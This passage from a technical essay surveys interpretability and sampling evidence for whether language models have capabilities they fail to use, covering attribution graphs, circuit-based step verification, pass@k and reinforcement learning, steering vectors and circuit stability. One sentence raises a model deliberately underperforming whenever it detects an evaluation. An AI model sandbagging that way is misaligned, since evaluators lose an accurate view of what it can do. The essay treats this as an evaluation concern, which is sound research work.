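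The graph supports the conclusion that the model computed this sum rather than recalling it whole, although it did recall the last digit of 6 + 9. The model also used the same last-digit feature outside arithmetic. In a list of academic references, the feature was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct prediction is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is more direct evidence of a shared capability than an overlap between two circuits, because the replacement had the same predictable effect on the last digit in a new setting.

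These paths also complicate the earlier choice between a full procedure for addition and a shortcut that drops carries. Suppose a model of this kind answered 85. Someone who forgot to carry would get the same answer, but this model doesn't carry. Its last-digit path could have worked properly while its size estimate came out at 88 instead of 92, since 85 is the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5. An evaluator with only the answers would record a dropped carry. With a good graph, they could see that both paths ran and that the size estimate was too imprecise, which would mean the model used the capability but it failed.

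### When the expected features are missing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

In their study of rhyming poems, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had apparently picked a rhyme in advance and written towards it.

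They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. They give two possible explanations for the other half. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no features for the words it planned. The use rate for planning could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.

In a separate test, researchers activated planning features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. This measure resembles r, the success rate when an experimenter makes a capability run, but here success meant only that the line ended with the chosen word. In the published examples, the new lines generally do not rhyme with the first line.

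Some important steps can't appear in these graphs because the attention patterns are fixed. A graph can include the information that a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. In a clear example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in French. The features for opposites seemed to produce "large" by changing which words attention heads attended to, so the graph was missing the step that turned "small" into its opposite. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed when they intervene, so their tests would miss this kind of effect too.

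### Predicting wrong steps from graphs

A researcher can study only a few graphs by hand. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a program to analyze many at once in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced every MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an ordinary transcoder, had the model solve problems in written steps, and labelled each step right or wrong. The problems were true-or-false expressions, arithmetic with several operations, and school word problems from GSM8K. The researchers discarded steps after the first mistake because they were ambiguous, since a correct calculation might start from a wrong number.

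Circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV) builds one graph per reasoning step, traced from the step's last token. It summarises each graph in statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly they are active, how densely they are connected, the length of the paths from prompt to output, and the model's uncertainty about the next token. A classifier learns from these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

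The main measure, AUROC, is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 50. The table also gives the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and AUPR summarises it over all thresholds. Guessing scores an AUPR roughly equal to the percentage of steps that are wrong.

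| Problems | Wrong steps | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | AUPR, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 0.97% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 28.92% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 14.3% |

The baselines used either the model's output probabilities or its raw activations, and CRV beat them on every set of problems. But even with an AUROC of 92.47, most of its warnings can be wrong. Suppose someone uses CRV on 10,000 arithmetic steps, of which 120 are wrong, and sets the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the errors, or 114. CRV would also flag 37.09% of the correct steps, which is about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. On GSM8K the same calculation gives just under 8%, hardly better than the 6.6% from flagging steps at random.

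The classifier depends less on the graph's shape than the idea of a structural signature suggests. Removing the statistics on connections and paths lowered the arithmetic AUROC only to 90.89, while removing those on how active and influential the features were lowered it to 88.31. Zhao and colleagues traced the graph from the last token of a step, when the model had already written any mistake, so some of the signal may come from how the model processes a wrong number already in its text. When they traced it from just before the step instead, the AUROC fell to 85.95 for arithmetic, still above the best baseline, and barely changed for GSM8K.

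The signs of error in one kind of problem were poor predictors of errors in another. The next table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test problems.

| Trained on | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than guessing on word problems, even though they involve arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. But many errors in word problems may come from misreading the story, in which case the model applied its arithmetic capability correctly to the wrong numbers. The classifier cannot distinguish between these explanations because its only labels are "right" and "wrong".

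When the researchers plotted the graph statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell inside the region covered by the right ones, and part of that region contained only right steps. They describe many errors as near misses, structurally similar to valid steps. That similarity would fit a model that used the right capability and still failed, but it does not show that this happened, because two graphs can have similar totals for active features and connections without sharing any features.

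### Correcting a step by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues got closer to a cause by examining individual errors. When evaluating (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the statistics behind the warning to find a single feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to reach the correct answer, 147.

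Under the accuracy formula, the original step counts only as a failure. The intervention shows more specifically that, on this problem, the model could add but chose to multiply instead. Its multiplication was correct, since 7 × 14 is 98, and so was its addition once it attempted it.

The evidence is limited to a case study. The researchers knew which operation was wrong, and suppressing multiplication in a problem with only two operations left addition as the obvious alternative. In a second case, they corrected a minus-sign error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. They do not claim to have a general method for correcting errors. To estimate how often the model's errors come from a wrong choice, someone would have to apply the same kind of correction to a large random sample of wrong steps. They would also have to apply it to correct steps, to see how often it made them wrong.

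### Failures to use retrieved evidence

Models can also fail when the prompt contains the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs from right and wrong answers on three sets of questions that require facts from several passages. They used 500 right and 500 wrong answers per set from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and found similar differences in Qwen3 8B.

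Guo and colleagues build graphs that combine all the features at each token position, so each node stands for a token and each edge for one token's influence on another. When the model answered correctly, the longest chains of influence were longer, tokens had more connections, and influence was less concentrated on a single token. On one set of questions, right answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers involved more in the early layers. Guo and colleagues infer that the model combined evidence when it was right and matched surface features of the text when it was wrong.

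In these terms, many of the failures would be cases where the model did not use its capability for combining evidence. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the right and wrong answers came from different questions. The questions the model got wrong may have had longer passages or less familiar subjects, which could change the graph even if the model used the same method. Sampling several answers to the same question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones would remove that difference.

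Guo and colleagues also studied prompts that mixed useful passages with distracting ones. They report that, in wrong answers, the retrieved text increasingly dominated while the question lost influence. When they intervened to keep the question influential, the model made fewer errors. The intervention is better evidence than the graph statistics because it changes the suspected cause. However, it could have helped either by making the model attempt the right task or by making its attempts more successful.

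### Graphs made of ordinary neurons

All these studies assume that neurons are too hard to interpret and that a transcoder's benefits outweigh its errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It argues that earlier comparisons measured the wrong part of the MLP block's computation. An MLP block computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them to form its output. Researchers had usually tested the mixed output, but Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

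They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP runs the model normally but treats its nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers when calculating gradients, much as the graph method does with attention. It then scores neurons much as edge attribution patching scores edges, and it can also work without a corrupted input. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. That circuit was about as compact as those made from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct activations instead of imitating a block.

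Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method returned 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name other capitals. Finding the same steps in a different model with different units makes it less likely that transcoders created them. But the researchers were looking for these groups and chose the 23 neurons by hand, so their result is not an independent discovery.

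One neuron was active in the step from a state to its capital. Adjusting it made the model answer most of 50 questions that required this step with the state, such as "Texas", instead of the capital. In these cases the model completed the first step and failed at the second, so an evaluator should not conclude from the mistake that it can't identify which state Dallas is in.

Using the model's own neurons avoids both the need to train a substitute network and the error nodes that come with one. The attention patterns remain fixed, though, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Agreement between neurons and transcoders also would not prove that a circuit was the only one that could explain the output.

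Researchers could also decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. They would try to split the parameters into simpler parts and find which parts each input needs. Like neurons, these would be parts of the model itself, but researchers would still have to name them and test by intervention whether the model had used them.

### Cost, scale and access

Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 high-end GPUs. Each layer's transcoder had 131,072 features, or about 4 million across the 32 layers. Once trained, a transcoder can be reused for any number of graphs, but each new model needs its own, and every graph takes further computation. Zhao and colleagues think CRV takes too much computation to be a practical checker and present it as a research tool.

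Long outputs are also hard to trace because each graph explains only one token. A full account of a 2,000-token answer would need 2,000 graphs and some way to connect them. Tracing one token per written step requires fewer graphs but misses whatever happens between those tokens. Zhao and colleagues also avoided models trained to reason at length, because such models search and backtrack in ways that could obscure a single step. But evaluators might most want to know whether a failed attempt used the right method when testing these models.

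None of these studies traced a developer's largest model. The largest open models in them have eight or nine billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, but it was the lightweight model in its family, and Anthropic has not published its size.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are closed, but they can use the same method on other models. Anthropic released software that builds graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) reported that the site had begun to support interventions and graphs for Qwen3 4B. Outside evaluators of a closed model still have only its outputs,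 including the model's own explanation of how it reached them.

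## Evidence that a capability is present but rarely applied

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost always fail a test that allows only one. With enough attempts, it will probably succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Sampling many answers to the same question is therefore the simplest way to look for a capability that a model rarely applies, and it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

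A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A low pass@1 with a high pass@100 shows that the model can produce right answers but usually doesn't, without showing why. Like accuracy, pass@k doesn't separate how often a model uses a capability from how often it succeeds when it does. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each attempt would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

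Repeated sampling can also miss a capability at any practical k. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). Sampling would also miss a capability if the model deliberately underperformed whenever it detected an evaluation.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Repeated sampling is central to a dispute about reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model scores much higher than the base model it started from. The dispute is over whether it has learned to solve new problems or only does more often what the base model could already do.

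*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when k was small, but their base models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The AIME problems that a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

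To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and gave at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. It did the same for five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge. The programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results, and guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

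The base models therefore had a working route to these answers, which is better evidence of a rarely applied capability than a right answer alone. There is less evidence for their stronger claim, that the base models already contained all the solution paths of the trained ones. That claim rests partly on how much probability a base model assigned to a trained model's solutions, which they measured on just two problems. They also left open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base.

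Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model stayed well above its base model even at large k, so it seems to have gained something the base model lacked.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers an idealised account of why the base model overtakes. A model chooses among fixed strategies, and RLVR changes only how often it chooses each one:

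w_j ∝ w_j⁰ · exp(τ f_j)

Here w_j⁰ is the probability of choosing strategy j before training, w_j is the probability afterwards, f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems, and τ is the amount of training. Suppose strategy 1 solves 70 problems out of 100 and strategy 2 solves the other 30. A base model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@100 of almost 100%. After training with τ = 11.5, the model uses strategy 1 on 99% of attempts, and pass@1 rises to about 70%. But its success rate on the other 30 problems falls to 1%, which lowers pass@100 to 89%.

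Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, the model can improve without lowering its success rate on any of them. This explains how RLVR could narrow a model's range, but Liu assumes rather than shows that RLVR cannot extend it, because the analysis doesn't allow new strategies to appear.

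*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Yue and colleagues trained with eight attempts per problem. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts fail 85% of the time, and training has no correct answer to reinforce. In a study of 3,000 prompts, ordinary training lost some of these problems, but a version that kept the model close to its base on them preserved the rare solutions. Training can therefore raise a model's overall score while making it apply a rarely used capability even less often.

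### Combining skills that a model already has

Evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can add capabilities comes mostly from tasks that combine skills. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), a model first learned individual functions such as f and g without seeing f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, which it could also do in new settings.

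*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied pass@k to a task that combines remembered facts with facts given in the prompt. If the model had already learned to use each kind of fact separately, reinforcement learning produced an advantage that persisted up to k = 512. If it had trained on the combined task without enough of the separate skills, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by k = 32. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning created a new capability in the first case. The gap at k = 512 is good evidence for that, but it doesn't rule out that the earlier model had the capability and applied it very rarely.

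Other studies found less transfer. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. A model that had not seen those examples did not improve, even though it had the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on individual mathematical skills, but limited gains on problems that combine them and accuracy near zero on most problems that need a new strategy. However, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped models generalise to new problems in a way that pass@k does not reveal. It studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

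In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) traces the disagreement to the models' starting points and proposes testing, before training, whether the base model ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step when the steps are arranged for it. If it can do both, reinforcement learning can make its existing solutions more frequent, but if it can do only the steps, it still has to learn to combine them.

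In Qu's experiments on three small models, some models could reliably carry out every step but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution during training. Once they had seen a modest number of worked examples combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a model needs some outside structure, such as a planned sequence of problems, before it can learn from rewards on problems it has never solved.

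Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different problems. When a base model occasionally writes a valid complete solution, RLVR is probably making the model use an existing capability more often. But a model that can do every step and never combines them has only the parts of a capability, so training that teaches it to combine them adds a new ability.

### Steering base models at moments chosen by reasoning models

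Pass@k shows that a base model can reason correctly, but not whether it could have done so on the attempts that failed. To find out, researchers have to trigger the capability. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* using steering vectors, directions added to a model's activations to produce a behaviour.

They used nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained by reinforcement learning. Four more, from the R1-Distill family, were trained by distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The last, QwQ-32B, was trained on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning.

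The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences by type of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. A very small sparse autoencoder grouped the activations into 5 to 15 categories, and another language model named the categories. When the researchers retrained one of these autoencoders five times, 93.3% of its features matched between runs, whereas the features in large dictionaries often change from one run to the next.

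Next, they trained one steering vector per category. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the places where the two models would have written different next tokens. At each place, they added the current category's vector to the base model's activations and adjusted the vector to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token. They also trained a small network to set how strongly the vector was applied.

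Finally, they built a hybrid. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where the two agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model before it writes the token. The measure of success is

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

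where each term is an accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its ORZ counterpart 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. The table gives the percentage recovered for every pair. The fourth column is for 1,000 problems that the researchers kept out of training, and the fifth is the average of the three benchmarks.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Held-out mathematics | Average | Tokens steered |
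|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 | 95 | 5–7% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 81 | 5–9% |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 | 62 | 6–7% |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 | 68 | 12% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 | −2 | 12–16% |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 | −3 | 13–18% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 | 19 | 13–15% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 20 | 23–24% |
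| QwQ-32B (mixed) | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 20 | 22–29% |

The four models trained by reinforcement learning averaged about 76%, with steering on roughly 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, but the four distilled models in the table average 8.5%, and the average is 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones.

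The comparison at 32 billion parameters is especially useful because all three reasoning models came from the same base. On MATH500, the base model scored about 61%, and ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B both scored above 95%, leaving similar gaps to close. The hybrid recovered 60% of the gap with ORZ-32B but 15% of the gap with R1-Distill-32B, even though it steered about twice as many tokens for R1-Distill-32B. If this procedure could teach a base model almost anything, it should have worked for both.

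### Whether the steering supplied the ability

In every hybrid solution, the reasoning model, which can already solve most of the problems, processes each token the base model proposes. The hybrid may therefore succeed partly because the stronger model repeatedly indicates where the solution is going wrong. Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ pairs and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH500.

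| Version of the hybrid | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B |
|---|---|
| Full method | About 77% for both |
| Random category at each steered token | 20–28% |
| Random directions of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and categories, with only the learned strength kept | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

These results show that both the learned directions and the choice among them matter, so an arbitrary disturbance at the right moment is not enough. The results for random positions show that timing matters too, but not what it contributes. The timing could provide the information that this is a good moment to check a result, or that the token the base model was about to write is wrong.

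A few vectors applied to a few tokens could carry enough information to supply the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they can't. In a hypothetical solution of 500 tokens with 50 of them steered, the reasoning model selects 50 positions and one of up to 15 categories at each. Those choices could carry up to about 430 bits, while ten bits are enough to specify any AIME answer. The amount of useful information must be far smaller in practice, because the researchers did not train the categories to transmit answers, and a vector for checking results has no obvious way to convey that the result is 27. Still, the possibility needs to be tested, and counting the vectors doesn't test it.

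One such test would replace the reasoning model with a classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If the hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the timing of the steering would not depend on a model that could already solve the problem. Researchers could also turn off steering on digits and other tokens that state a result.

The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's tokens, so they may also have given the base model general habits, such as how to lay out a solution. They can't contain memorised answers to the held-out problems. Low recovery for the distilled models is also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, better vectors might have recovered more.

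Even if the steering supplied no part of any answer, the results would show only that the base model can carry out reasoning steps when another model chooses when to use them. Deciding when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem. A base model that can't make those decisions lacks the capability under the domain definition, which requires right answers over a range of inputs, though it has many of the necessary parts under the internal-computations definition.

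### A shared direction with different effects

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of a base model having a representation without the behaviour. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops partway through a solution and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They used Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, the same pair for which Venhoff and colleagues later recovered none of the gap.

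They had the distilled model write solutions to 300 problems and marked where it backtracked. They then ran this text through the base model and computed

v = average activation just before backtracking − average activation overall

using tokens about 8 to 13 places before each change of approach. Adding v to the distilled model made it backtrack much more often. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had a similar effect, and the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would score 1).

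Neither vector made the base model backtrack at any strength the researchers tested. The base model's activations contained a signal that the distilled model used to trigger backtracking, but the base model did not use it that way. Training apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. If the researchers had only compared the directions, they could have concluded that the base model could already backtrack but rarely did.

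They also found that v did not directly make the word "wait" more probable. It had a larger effect than several other vectors and random noise, although noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often. The direction v was active in many places where the model did not backtrack and sometimes inactive where it did, so it can be only part of the mechanism. The study covers only one pair of models, and a different vector might still make the base model backtrack.

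Base models from another family can sometimes do something similar without steering. When Yue and colleagues sampled a Qwen base model 2,048 times on the hardest AIME problems, the model reconsidered its own work in some of the correct solutions. Results about one base model's unused capabilities may therefore not hold for another.

### When a very small change is enough

An intervention too small to contain a skill is more likely to have revealed one the model already had. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) kept all of a model's parameters fixed and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training on six mathematics benchmarks.

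The vector mainly affected the first token of the answer, making "To" much more probable. To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers removed the vector and placed "To" at the start of the base model's answers. Accuracy rose by 10–11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The word "To" contains no mathematics and was the same for every problem, so the base model must already have been able to solve the additional problems. Without the added word, it presumably started some of its answers in a way that led to worse solutions.

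The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned Llama model, where the favoured first word was "Step". A vector at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model did more than the last-layer vector. It made the model more likely to write "calculations" instead of "solution", which may have made it less likely to finish too early.

The Qwen result also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap that Venhoff and colleagues recovered. Their base models were mostly from the Qwen family. If some of those models failed because of poor openings or layout, steering could fix those failures without triggering a dormant reasoning step. A suitable control would give the base model its best opening words before measuring the gap.

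Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the instruction-tuned version 94% as much as that version's own vectors did. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. When a vector transfers, both models probably contain the later components that respond to it.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them to behave differently. The original capability usually remained, and fine-tuning added only a small change on top of it, which they called a wrapper. When they fine-tuned the network again on a task that needed the old capability, it returned after only a few training steps. This supports the idea, raised earlier about safety fine-tuning, that a model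 may stop doing something without losing the circuit for it, but it doesn't show that every kind of fine-tuning in a large model works that way.

### Gains in models with thinking switched off

Some recent models can use the same parameters either to write a long chain of reasoning before answering (thinking on) or to answer more directly with less compute (thinking off). Developers sometimes train such a model further with thinking off and report higher scores in that mode. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) examines how much of this improvement comes from the model resuming the kind of reasoning it already did with thinking on.

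They used 120 competition problems to study Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B after reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on worked solutions, or a form of self-distillation. For each original model, they computed v, its average activation with thinking on minus its average activation with thinking off. They then used v in both directions.

Adding the direction v to the original model with thinking off reproduced 92–110% of the best accuracy gain from training and closed about 70% of the gap between thinking off and thinking on. The researchers added v at every token, so no other model chose when to apply it. The direction came entirely from the original model, so it contained nothing learned in the later training.

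Next, they measured how far training had moved each model along v, and subtracted that amount. The share of the gain that disappears is

leakage ratio = (trained − trained with v subtracted) / (trained − original)

where each term is an accuracy with thinking off. If a model improved from 20% to 40%, for example, and fell back to 30% after the subtraction, the ratio would be 0.5. Across nine trained versions whose scores had improved, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.79.

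Several checks make it unlikely that the subtraction simply damaged the models. Subtracting random vectors of the same size left accuracy almost unchanged. Two other trained versions had moved the opposite way along v and lost accuracy, and reversing that movement raised their accuracy again. The subtraction did make some answers repetitive, but 91% of the drop in accuracy remained when the researchers counted only answers that ended normally.

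This is stronger evidence of an unused capability than the hybrid experiment provides. The original model could certainly reason better than it did with thinking off, because it did so with thinking on. The counter-steering shows that the trained model's improvement depended partly on moving towards the thinking-on state. The rest of the gain is not necessarily a new capability, because, as Liu and Honavar point out, one direction may miss other ways the model resumes its earlier reasoning.

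For the same gain in accuracy, the steered models produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many phrases typical of thinking mode as the trained models did. The trained models seem to have used that kind of reasoning more selectively.

### Steps that run too late

A capability can also fail to help because the model applies it too late. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) examined two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". The models usually identified the performer in early layers and looked for the spouse in later ones. If the first step finished too late, the remaining layers might lack the facts needed for the second.

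To test this, Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it more layers for the second step. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This suggests that the model often had both facts and could connect them if it had more layers. But a question counted as corrected if any copy worked, and recognising which one worked requires knowing the answer. A fixed rule for choosing the layers would probably correct fewer questions.

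A model can start the right procedure but not finish it, as happens when it answers after too few steps of computation. This lowers how often the capability succeeds when the model uses it, rather than how often the model uses it.

### Controls that separate revealing from installing

An intervention that raises a model's score may reveal a capability the model already had, add a new one, or do some of both. The studies above used different controls to tell these possibilities apart.

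| Control | Question it helps to answer | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions or noise of similar size | Would any disturbance have the same effect? | Venhoff and colleagues, Ward and colleagues, Liu and Honavar |
| A fixed cue that contains no information about the problem | Did the intervention supply the answer? | Sinii and colleagues |
| Removing the change from the trained model | Does the trained model depend on it? | Liu and Honavar |
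| The same intervention on the original model and the trained one | Do both models respond to it in the same way? | Ward and colleagues |
| Reading the model's rare correct solutions | Were the successes lucky guesses? | Yue and colleagues |

Random directions are the most common control, but they can't show that a capability was already there, because a vector that taught the model something new would also outperform a random one. To show that, researchers also need a model known to lack the capability. They could train a small model on text with no multiplication in it, apply the same method for learning steering vectors, and test it on multiplication. If its score rose as much as an ordinary model's, the method could teach the skill, so a similar rise in another model would be poor evidence that the skill was already there. None of the steering studies above included such a model. The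 distilled pairs are a partial substitute, because the same method mostly failed on them, but nobody knows exactly what their base models lacked.

Testing vectors on new material is also important. If a vector learned from algebra problems also improves geometry, it is less likely to have added a specific procedure to the model. Venhoff and colleagues tested their vectors on new problems, but all the problems were mathematical.

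The amount of training a model needs to perform a task well can help show whether it already had the capability, if there is a similar model to compare it with. Suppose 200 examples raise a model's accuracy on a task from 5% to 90%. That alone doesn't show that the capability was present, because models can learn some simple tasks from very few examples. But if a similar model with no earlier training on the subject needed 50,000 examples to reach the same accuracy, the first model must have had most of what it needed before the 200 examples.

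## Evidence that a capability works only on some inputs

A model can also score low because it consistently uses a method that works on only some inputs. Extra attempts or a better prompt would then help little. To detect such a method, researchers compare the model's internal computation on different kinds of input. If a model has a sound procedure for addition, the same parts should do the same work on short and long sums. If it relies on several tricks instead, different parts should matter for different sums, or a necessary step should be missing on the sums it gets wrong.

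Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model that learns a separate method for each length of number can be expected to fail at some lengths, because its capacity is finite and it can't learn a method for every length. A single procedure that repeats the same steps doesn't have that limit.

### Measuring circuit stability

Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as sums of different lengths, and finds a circuit for each one. Most researchers keep the important edges and discard the rest, but Sun gives every edge e a graded score on each subtask s:

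c_s(e) = average over s of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

L measures how bad the output is, so an edge scores highly if ablating it makes the output much worse. The full list of scores, c_s, is a soft circuit. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each by importance and computes Spearman's rank correlation, K, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

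Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if K is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if

average of K(c_s, c_t) > ε

where s and t are two subtasks drawn at random, in proportion to how common they are. If there are several ways of dividing up the task, the lowest of these averages has to exceed ε.

Whether a model counts as stable depends on the threshold ε and on how common each kind of input is. Suppose easy sums make up 95% of a task and hard sums 5%, and their circuits have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation is 1 when the same subtask is drawn twice, so the average over pairs of draws is 0.95² + 0.05² + 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.92. The model is stable if ε is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95. If the two kinds of sum were equally common, the average would be only 0.6. Sun chose this weighting so that differences on rare problems count for little, but an evaluator worried about rare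 failures would want them to count for more.

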